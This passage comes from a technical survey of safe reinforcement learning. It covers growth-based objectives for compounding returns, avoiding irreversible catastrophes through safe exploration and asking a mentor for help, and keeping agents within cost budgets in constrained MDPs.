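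Two further tests used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, and changed the machine between training and testing. On the cart-pole task, the transformation helped slightly when the pole was made twice as long and the test lasted 200 steps instead of 100. On a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, one link was made 50% longer. The agent with the transformation still succeeded, while the ordinary agent's reward fell close to the minimum.

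These results come from five runs per method and show robustness to a changed machine more than protection from ruin, because the arm has no compounding wealth and no fatal state. The researchers note that transformed returns should be easier for a gradient method to optimise, which could explain some of the improvement. Their algorithm also needs a whole run of returns before it can update the policy. The transformation depends only on the return so far, though in a complex environment it may have to depend on the state as well.

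### Adding long-run growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, put growth into the objective directly:

maximise (1 − w) × expected return + w × long-run growth rate

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When returns compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the long-run growth rate. For a standard model of compounding with random fluctuations, they show that this rate is the average of

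μ − σ²/2

over the states the agent visits, where μ is the mean growth per step and σ its standard deviation. In the coin game with everything staked, μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, which gives about −0.05. The formula resembles a mean-variance objective, but here the penalty on variance has nothing to do with a taste for steady results. Fluctuations slow compound growth, and σ²/2 is approximately how much they slow it.

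The theory assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This rules out absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, so the theory does not cover a robot that can be destroyed.

In practice the agent has to estimate growth from its rewards. Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards over a window of N steps and take the Nth root of the total, keeping its sign. This works even when the total is negative, but the result is only loosely a growth rate. In their cart-pole test, each step with the pole balanced earns 1 point and N is 5. Five balanced steps give an estimate of about 1.38, although the total rises by a fixed amount each step, not by a percentage.

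Baumann and colleagues compared the method with ordinary multi-step Q-learning on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It did better for every non-zero weight on Lunar Lander and for most weights on cart-pole. Both median and mean rewards rose. The Lunar Lander comparison is not fully controlled, because the new method used separate windows of data while the baseline used overlapping ones. They report that the method also learns a winning policy in the coin game when w is 1. The method works only with a discrete set of actions, and the designer has to tune both w and N.

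### Training over repeated decisions

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) make the agent face the same decision several times in each training episode and carry its wealth from one decision to the next. They do not change the reward or the objective.

In their first experiment, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a risky one either halves it, with probability p, or doubles it. An agent should switch to the safe action when p passes about 53 per cent if it maximises expected wealth, or about 37 per cent if it maximises long-run growth. The researchers trained 40 agents for each setting with a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. Agents that made one decision per episode switched close to 53 per cent, and the switch moved towards 37 per cent as the number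 of decisions per episode increased.

The second experiment let an actor-critic choose what share of its wealth to invest in an asset that either triples or loses 80 per cent. If the chance of tripling is one half, the Kelly criterion gives a share of 37.5 per cent, while mean wealth is highest when the agent invests everything. Agents trained on single rounds behaved like expected-value maximisers. As episodes lengthened to a maximum of 20 rounds, the agents' choices moved close to the Kelly criterion. A single network trained to find the right share for every probability was harder to stabilise and needed longer training.

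The result is surprising because the reward in the second experiment is still the change in wealth over the episode, so investing everything gives the highest expected reward with 20 rounds, just as it does with one. At even odds, about 87 per cent of that expectation comes from runs with at least 18 wins, which occur about once in 5,000 episodes. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that the agent mostly experiences typical outcomes. It learns to be cautious because it sees too little of the upper tail, and an agent with far more data, or a better way of estimating the mean, could return to investing everything. PPO's losing policy in the coin game is a warning, since PPO had also trained on episodes of repeated rounds.

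### Is this only logarithmic utility?

In the coin game, maximising long-run growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Economists have long used the logarithm as a utility function, which describes how much a person values each level of wealth. An obvious objection is that the ergodicity approach just gives the agent a cautious person's preferences.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics, the research programme behind these methods, as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They also argue that growth optimisation is limited because it is always incompatible with expected utility theory. Expected utility theory allows two people with equal wealth to choose different stakes without either being mistaken, whereas growth optimisation prescribes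 a quarter for both.

Verbruggen and colleagues reply that a utility function expresses personal preferences, while an ergodicity transformation follows from how wealth changes. The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose each toss adds 50 points or removes 40, however much the agent has. These rewards are already ergodic and need no transformation, so an agent using the ergodicity approach would accept the bet, provided that a string of losses cannot force it to stop playing. An agent with logarithmic utility and 60 points would refuse. Baumann and colleagues add that their account suits machines because it does not rely on psychology. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) also reject the view, which they attribute to Ford and Kay, that the theory works only where there is no measurable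 uncertainty.

The reply explains why the logarithm suits the coin game if the aim is long-run growth for one agent, but not why that should be the aim. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents with independent coins and shares their wealth out equally after every round. If they all stake everything, the pool typically grows by about 4.9 per cent a round, compared with 0.6 per cent for a single agent staking a quarter of its wealth. Staking everything is therefore the better policy for that operator, even though it ruins almost every agent that plays alone.

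## Can an agent learn to avoid a mistake it cannot survive?

An agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it, so it needs information about fatal actions before it tries them. That information may be an assumption about the environment, a record of earlier runs or advice from a mentor. If the information is wrong, the agent can still take a fatal action.

### A trap with two actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a world called "Heaven or Hell". The agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

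Suppose two versions of this world differ only in which action is the good one. An agent that picks action 1 with probability p fails with probability 1 − p in one version and p in the other, so its average probability of failure across the two is one half, whatever p is. No algorithm can improve on this average, because the agent makes the decisive choice before it has observed anything.

A harmless third option keeps the agent alive but doesn't determine which action it should take. Suppose the agent can stay put and earn 0.5 points per step, or try an unknown action that permanently yields either 1 point per step or 0. It misses out on half a point per step if it never tries an action that would yield 1, or if it tries one that yields 0. A filter that blocks dangerous actions doesn't remove the problem either, because someone has to specify which actions are dangerous.

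### Why random exploration is fatal

García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try. Suppose a state offers four actions, one of which destroys the agent. On 90 per cent of visits the agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and on the other 10 per cent it picks one of the four at random. Even if it never rates the fatal action best, it takes that action on 2.5 per cent of visits. Its chance of surviving 100 visits is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent, and half of all such agents are destroyed by the 28th visit.

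Exploring less over time delays the fatal action but doesn't prevent it if exploration declines too slowly. If the exploration rate is 1/n on the nth visit, about 26 per cent of agents survive 100 visits and 8 per cent survive 10,000. A faster decline would let some agents survive for ever, but the standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible when an action is fatal.

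### How learning theory avoids the problem

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. They want the average regret per step to approach zero. If regret is 100 points after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points after a million, the average has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. If Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that enters Hell falls another point behind the reference policy at almost every step, so its average regret approaches 1 instead of zero.

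Standard guarantees exclude this case by assumption. Plaut and colleagues cite Jaksch and colleagues (2010), who assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can always recover from a mistake. Azar and colleagues (2017) instead assume that the agent returns to the start at regular intervals. Other researchers compare the agent only with the best it could have done in the states it reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell accumulates no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

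In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that researchers present recoverability as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practice. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel call the assumption ergodicity, but they use the word to describe which states an agent can reach, not the averages of its rewards as in the coin game.

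### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only if it can probably get home again. Suppose the operator may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is acceptable if the agent also has a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The operator chooses the probability δ (delta), which accounts for both chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. With δ = 0.98, a helicopter that is learning to fly should be able to land safely after a recall at least 98 per cent of the time.

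The return policy has to work without the agent knowing which possible world it is in. In one of their examples, two worlds are equally likely and each has a way back, but the agent doesn't know which way is open. This trip would count as safe under a definition that required only that a way back exist in each world.

Averaging the possible worlds is also a mistake. Suppose a door behind the agent is either locked for good or always open, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually, when its real chance is 50% however many times it tries.

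Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, like the variance problem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use an averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the chance of getting home. In their terrain experiments, a move that the agent thinks will succeed with probability p carries a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when p is one half. At every step, the algorithm finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition.

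They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height maps of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table gives the information the rover gained in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
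|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

Even requiring a 98 per cent chance of return more than doubled what the rover learned, because the unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. With the same requirement, a rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the unrestricted one. Requiring a 100 per cent chance of return made exploration impossible.

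The algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it replans, so δ limits the risk of each new plan, not of the whole expedition. If each of 100 plans carried a 2 per cent risk of getting stuck, about 13 per cent of rovers would complete them all. Most plans probably carry much less risk, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

The method also needs a belief about the environment before it starts. The rover's belief came from satellite height maps, and the designers specified which slopes it could climb. If that belief leaves out soft sand, the algorithm may calculate a 98 per cent chance of return and send the rover into sand that it can't get out of. If the belief is too pessimistic, the rover stays where it is.

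### Inferring safety from nearby states

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) distinguish the danger of being in a state from the difficulty of getting back from it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts with a model of where every action leads but not of which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, such as a measure of how gentle the slope is, and the agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold h.

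The agent estimates these values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A measurement at one place changes the estimates for places nearby, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. A smoothness limit L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance, lets the agent classify places it hasn't visited. A state s counts as safe if the agent already knows a safe state s′ for which

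lower bound at s′ − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

If the lower bound at a state is 5, the threshold is 2 and safety changes by at most 1 per metre, every state within 3 metres of it is safe. The agent adds a safe state to the region it may visit only if it can reach that state in one step from the existing region and get back through safe states. It then considers the states where a good measurement could make the safe region larger, goes to the one it is most uncertain about, takes the measurement and repeats the process.

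Moldovan and Abbeel argued against defining safety by a list of safe states, because danger can depend on how often an agent visits a state and what it does there. SafeMDP can use such a list because it assumes actions have no random effects. That assumption doesn't hold for a rover that may slip on each crossing.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the operator chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. The proof requires a safe starting point, correct knowledge of where actions lead and valid limits on how quickly safety changes. It does not guarantee that the agent will find a safe area on the far side of a dangerous one.

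SafeMDP was tested on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the safety limit was set at 25 to be more cautious. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area that it could safely reach. Without the requirement that it be able to get back, the rover soon reached a state from which it had no safe move. With that requirement but no slope limit, it drove over the edge of a crater, because its model of how it moved treated Mars as flat.

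The experiment used much less cautious settings than the theorem. The agent's estimate of safety has a margin of √β standard deviations on either side, and the theorem sets

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how irregular the safety function can be, γ measures how much t observations can reveal about it, and δ is now the allowed probability of failure. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ at least 1, the margin is more than 360 standard deviations. The experiment fixed β at 2, which gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the estimates are well calibrated, the true value falls below the estimate by more than that margin about 8 per cent of the time. Turchetta and colleagues wanted to show that less conservative settings could be safe in practice, and on this map they were. But they had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, which a designer can't do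 by trial and error on Mars.

If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the agent can be confident that a dangerous place is safe. For example, it may measure gentle slopes on both sides of a narrow crevasse and infer that the ground between them is safe. If the assumption is too cautious, the agent has to take many more measurements and may never leave its starting area.

### Learning from data, demonstrations and simulators

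An agent can also learn before it meets the danger. In offline reinforcement learning, it trains on a fixed record of earlier runs without acting in the environment. Wachi and colleagues call this a promising approach if enough data or an accurate simulator is available, because training then poses essentially no risk. But safety during training doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. Of the six offline algorithms in their survey, only three have a guarantee that covers the trained policy.

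Demonstrations from a competent teacher show the agent at least one way to survive. In the two-action trap, a record of someone taking the good action would be enough. The winners of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started with neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and their algorithm made only slight changes to these networks. According to García and Fernández, this reduced crashes indirectly. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues instead recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, learned a model of its dynamics from the recordings, found a good policy in that model and tested it on the real helicopter.

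Learning from a teacher's demonstrations is weakest in states the teacher never visited. García and Fernández warn that an agent that keeps exploring after its initial training can reach states where it has no information about what to do. An agent that stops exploring avoids some of this danger, but its performance depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. If the teacher never makes a serious mistake, the demonstrations also don't show how to recover from one.

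A simulator lets an agent restart after a fatal mistake, as regret theory assumes it can. The agent can then learn from being destroyed thousands of times, provided the simulator includes whatever would destroy it in reality. Suppose a simulator gives the delivery robot a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction on each trip through the crowd, when the true figure is 1 per cent. Over 100 simulated trips, the robot earns an average of about 8,560 points going through the crowd and 8,000 on the safe route, so it learns to use the crowd. At the true risk, the safe route earns more over 100 trips, but more training in the same simulator would make the robot more confident in choosing the crowd.

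### When should an agent ask for help?

A mentor can tell the agent about a particular state when the agent reaches it, but the agent has to recognise that it needs help before it acts. In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks for help when its estimates for all the available actions are similar. García and Fernández note that this works badly in mazes, where the actions' true values are similar because the agent can easily turn back.

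In earlier work, García and Fernández had the agent follow a teacher when it was more than a set distance from any state it knew. They later concluded that this could be too late, because the agent might already be in danger by then. Their revised rule makes the agent increasingly likely to follow the teacher as it approaches that distance. These rules are sensible, but they don't show how much help an agent needs to stay safe over a long run.

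Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study that problem mathematically. At each step t the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff μ (mu) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the regret is

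∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action)

An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of its chances at each step, so it can be close to zero even when the average regret is small. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps. The average difference in payoff is only 0.01, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the run is a million steps long and the risk is 0.1 per cent per step, the average difference is ten times smaller, but the agent's chance of survival is even lower. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as runs get longer.

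They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning the share of steps on which it asks for help must approach zero. In general, no algorithm can meet both requirements. They prove that if the share of queries approaches zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, its highest possible value. The agent is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

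The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. If the wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 0.001 per cent. More sections would make each mistake less dangerous, so the proof uses enough sections that the agent can't ask about most of them, but not so many that its mistakes become harmless.

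### A rule for asking, and what it guarantees

The agent can do better if the mentor's answers follow a pattern it can learn. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues starts with a class of possible mentor policies and gives each one a weight. It asks the mentor on a small, randomly chosen share of steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. On other steps it picks a policy at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and looks at the action that policy recommends.

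Before taking that action, the agent searches the inputs on which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one for which the mentor chose the same action. If the distance to that input is greater than a threshold, the agent asks for help. It may therefore ask for help even when the current input is close to many earlier ones, if the mentor chose a different action for those.

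The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The second part depends on an assumption called local generalisation, which says that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

If this holds, regret and the query rate both approach zero when the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is not too flexible. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard the class is to learn from a sequence of examples, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, is enough if the inputs are partly random, so that no small set of them is too likely.

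The agent doesn't need to see any payoffs, which is realistic because nobody observes the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. But learning can be extremely slow. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit on the query rate shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. This factor takes a million steps to fall to 0.1 with one dimension, and 10⁴² steps with ten.

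### High reward in a world with no way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions have irreversible effects. The 2025 paper proves that it can, with nearly the same algorithm. The result holds for an agent that never restarts, even if the number of possible states is infinite.

Regret in the new result compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, every later step adds to the agent's regret. The proof splits this regret into a part from being in worse states than the mentor and a part from choosing worse actions in those states. To limit the first part, it treats a harmful change in where the agent is likely to end up as a catastrophe, as defined in the earlier paper. Total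 regret over T steps can then be up to about T times the catastrophe regret, but the catastrophe regret approaches zero, so the average regret per step does too.

Average regret and the query rate now shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). That is faster than the earlier limit on queries, but with ten dimensions this factor still takes 10²² steps to reach 0.1. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

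A wrong measure of similarity could make the agent act alone when it should ask for help. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk rises abruptly at 3 millimetres. An agent that compares spots only by size may treat a 3.1-millimetre spot like a 3-millimetre one. Plaut and colleagues also show that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the class of policies is simple and the inputs are partly random.

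The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, since an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret by this definition. Kosoy's earlier method (2019) lets the agent do better than a mentor who always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action, but it assumes a finite number of states and possible worlds.

Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not fatal. Someone who recovers from food poisoning, for example, may be more careful about food afterwards. Such learning wouldn't help the robot on the crowd route, where every trip is either harmless or fatal.

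## How can an agent be kept within a limit on average?

A robot that strays onto prohibited ground can keep working, so its operator may accept some of these mistakes as long as the average stays low. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) allows this by setting a budget d for the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues describe this as one of the most popular ways to state a safety limit, because cost then has the same mathematical form as return, so an algorithm can handle both in the same way. But many guarantees for these algorithms apply to the average of all the policies tried during training, so the final policy may still exceed the budget.

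### One prohibited step per trip

Suppose the delivery robot can use only the safe route (80 points) and the shortcut (95 points and 5 prohibited steps). The operator allows an average of 1 prohibited step per trip. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected return is 80 + 15p and its expected number of prohibited steps is 5p. To stay within the limit, p can be at most 0.2, so the best policy takes the shortcut on an average of one trip in five and has an expected return of 83.

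A robot that always takes the same route can't match this, because the safe route earns only 80 and the shortcut uses five times the budget. Eitan Altman showed in his 1999 book on CMDPs that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, though that policy may have to choose actions at random. Kushwaha and colleagues mention this randomness for problems with several limits, but this example requires it with only one.

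A fixed penalty can't reliably produce the best policy either. If the robot loses λ points for each prohibited step, the shortcut scores 95 − 5λ, while the other route scores 80. The robot always takes the shortcut when λ is below 3 and never when λ is above 3. At exactly 3, both routes score 80, so every mixture is equally good and the robot has no reason to take the shortcut on just one trip in five.

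Achiam, Held and colleagues found a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and received a penalty for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it accumulated huge penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Planning with state-action frequencies

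If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a). The frequencies also have to agree with how the environment works:

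Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the right-hand sum covers every state s′ and action a′ that could lead to s. The equation sets visits to a state equal to starts in it plus discounted arrivals. Since the return, the budget constraint and this equation are all linear in x, standard software can find the frequencies with the highest return within the budget. In each state, the agent then takes each action in proportion to its frequency there.

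The can robot shows how this works when actions affect later states. If the robot starts with a high battery and always searches, its expected discounted number of flat batteries is about 0.49. If the operator sets a limit of 0.1, the best frequencies on a low battery are 1 for searching and about 1.21 for recharging, so the robot searches on about 45 per cent of its visits to that state. Its expected return is then 17.08, compared with 16.95 if it always recharges and 17.57 if it always searches.

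The robot could get the same result by following the always-searching policy in 21 per cent of runs and the recharging policy in the rest. Searching on 21 per cent of low-battery visits instead would use less than half the budget. The always-searching policy keeps the robot on a low battery for more of the time, so its runs account for more than 21 per cent of low-battery visits. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that an algorithm must therefore average its policies' state-action frequencies, not their action probabilities.

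### Adjusting the price during training

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can adjust the penalty as it learns. The Lagrangian combines the expected return J and the expected cost J_C into one score for a policy π:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm trains the policy on the reward r − λc, runs it to estimate its cost, and then updates the price:

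λ ← max[0, λ + K(J_C − d)]

K sets the size of the update. The price rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

Suppose K is 0.4, the price starts at 0, and the robot makes one trip between updates, always taking the better route at the current price. It takes the shortcut twice, which raises the price to 3.2. It then takes the safe route, and the price falls to 2.8. The next shortcut raises the price to 4.4, and four safe trips bring it back to 2.8. From then on, the same five trips repeat. The robot averages one prohibited step and 83 points per trip, but its policy at any moment is either always to take the shortcut or never to take it.

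A neural network makes the swings larger because it needs time to respond to a new penalty weight. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues trained an agent that had to divide its time between regions. The penalty weight passed the critical value after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not switch until about 8,000 updates later, and the weight kept rising in the meantime.

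### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update to the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost, is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. When the cost is above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost rises again.

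Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method calculates the price from three terms:

λ = max[0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D]

- Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. This term responds at once and disappears when the cost returns to the limit.
- I is the running total of the excess, which cannot go below zero. It keeps the price above zero when the cost is at the limit, where the agent would otherwise have no reason to stay.
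- D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise the price before the agent reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal and incur costs for touching hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term damped most of these swings with little loss of reward. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In a test with a four-legged robot, the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

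The right Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier and the three K settings must also be 10 times as high to produce the same policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

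### Limiting the cost of each update

Even a well-tuned penalty weight changes in response to costs the agent has already incurred. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. To do this, CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy from runs of the current one.

It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more cost the agent expects if it takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy there. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the equivalent for reward. Starting from the current policy π_k, CPO looks for a new policy π that will

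maximise E[A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The averages use the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new one would take. The prediction is accurate only if the new policy visits similar states. The last line therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

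Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. This guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost of 140 above the limit. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

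The program that carries out the update makes further approximations, replacing the reward and cost with linear estimates and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, all from sampled runs. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints, but those estimates may be wrong. If no step in the trust region appears to satisfy the budget, the program takes a step to reduce cost, without regard to reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that this kind of recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice.

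Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding to the cost a predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, CPO kept this stricter cost close to its limit. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. After about 350 updates, the four-legged robot learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the Lagrangian method could raise the penalty weight. With simpler robots, starting the penalty weight at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

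### Results on Safety Gym

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison on Safety Gym in 2019, and Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. Some of this difference may come from tuning, since the Lagrangian results depend heavily on how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes.

The advantage of PID control is also uncertain. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. The table shows the paper's results for a simulated car during training.

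| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53.00 | 73.00 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |

PID control had the lowest mean cost of the four but also the highest 99th percentile. A constraint on the mean doesn't stop individual runs from having a cost several times the mean.

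Safety-Gymnasium, a similar suite, appeared in 2023. In more recent tests on other tasks, the penalty weight still oscillates. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compared a new method with another on a quadrotor and on a building, with ten runs each. The other method's policy exceeded the limit about 4 times as often on the quadrotor and 9 times as often on the building. On the quadrotor, the other method took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the new one took fewer than 1,000.

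### The right price can give the wrong policy

For each multiplier λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian L that any policy can achieve. With the two delivery routes, g(λ) is 95 − 4λ for λ up to 3 and 80 + λ above that. The lowest value of g(λ) is 83, at λ = 3, and the best return within the budget is also 83. When these two values are equal, the problem has a zero duality gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best return achievable within the limits equals the optimal value of the Lagrangian dual problem. The result holds for any constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards and costs if some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The proof uses state-action frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there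 is a policy with those frequencies, so an operator can always trade return against cost by mixing policies.

An algorithm can find the penalty that the theorem identifies, and a policy with the highest score under it, and still use five times the budget. With a penalty of 3 for each unit over the budget, the policy that always takes the shortcut scores 95 − 3 × (5 − 1) = 83, the same as the best policy within the budget.

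Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that algorithms of this kind converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Two years later, the same four researchers published a counterexample in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses at random between the two moves available in each place, it spends exactly a third of its time in each. With fixed weights on the regions, the agent breaks the one-third requirement by either spending half its time at the base or staying in one region forever, unless the weights make every policy equally good.

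The theorem can also fail if the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to work under the worst ones. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when the probabilities are known exactly.

### Getting a policy to deploy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the policy keep changing after deployment. The agent learns how to act for every possible weighting of the requirements, and the weights continue to change as it runs. Each weight in effect tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on that requirement. In a test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The guarantee applies to the long-run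 average of one continuous run, so the agent may still break the limit for a while.

Another option is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may break the limit badly. In the delivery example, one in five of the stored policies would always take the shortcut.

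Their method instead gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, which removes the ties between policies. Suppose the bonus equals the entropy of the robot's route choice, a measure of randomness that is highest when both routes are equally likely. The robot then takes the shortcut with probability

1/[1 + exp(5λ − 15)]

This probability changes smoothly with the penalty and is 20 per cent when the penalty is about 3.28. The algorithm can therefore settle on one policy that stays within the limit.

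Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error of both the best return and the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of policy updates grows as the error to the power −3.5, so reducing the error tenfold could take about 3,000 times as many updates.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

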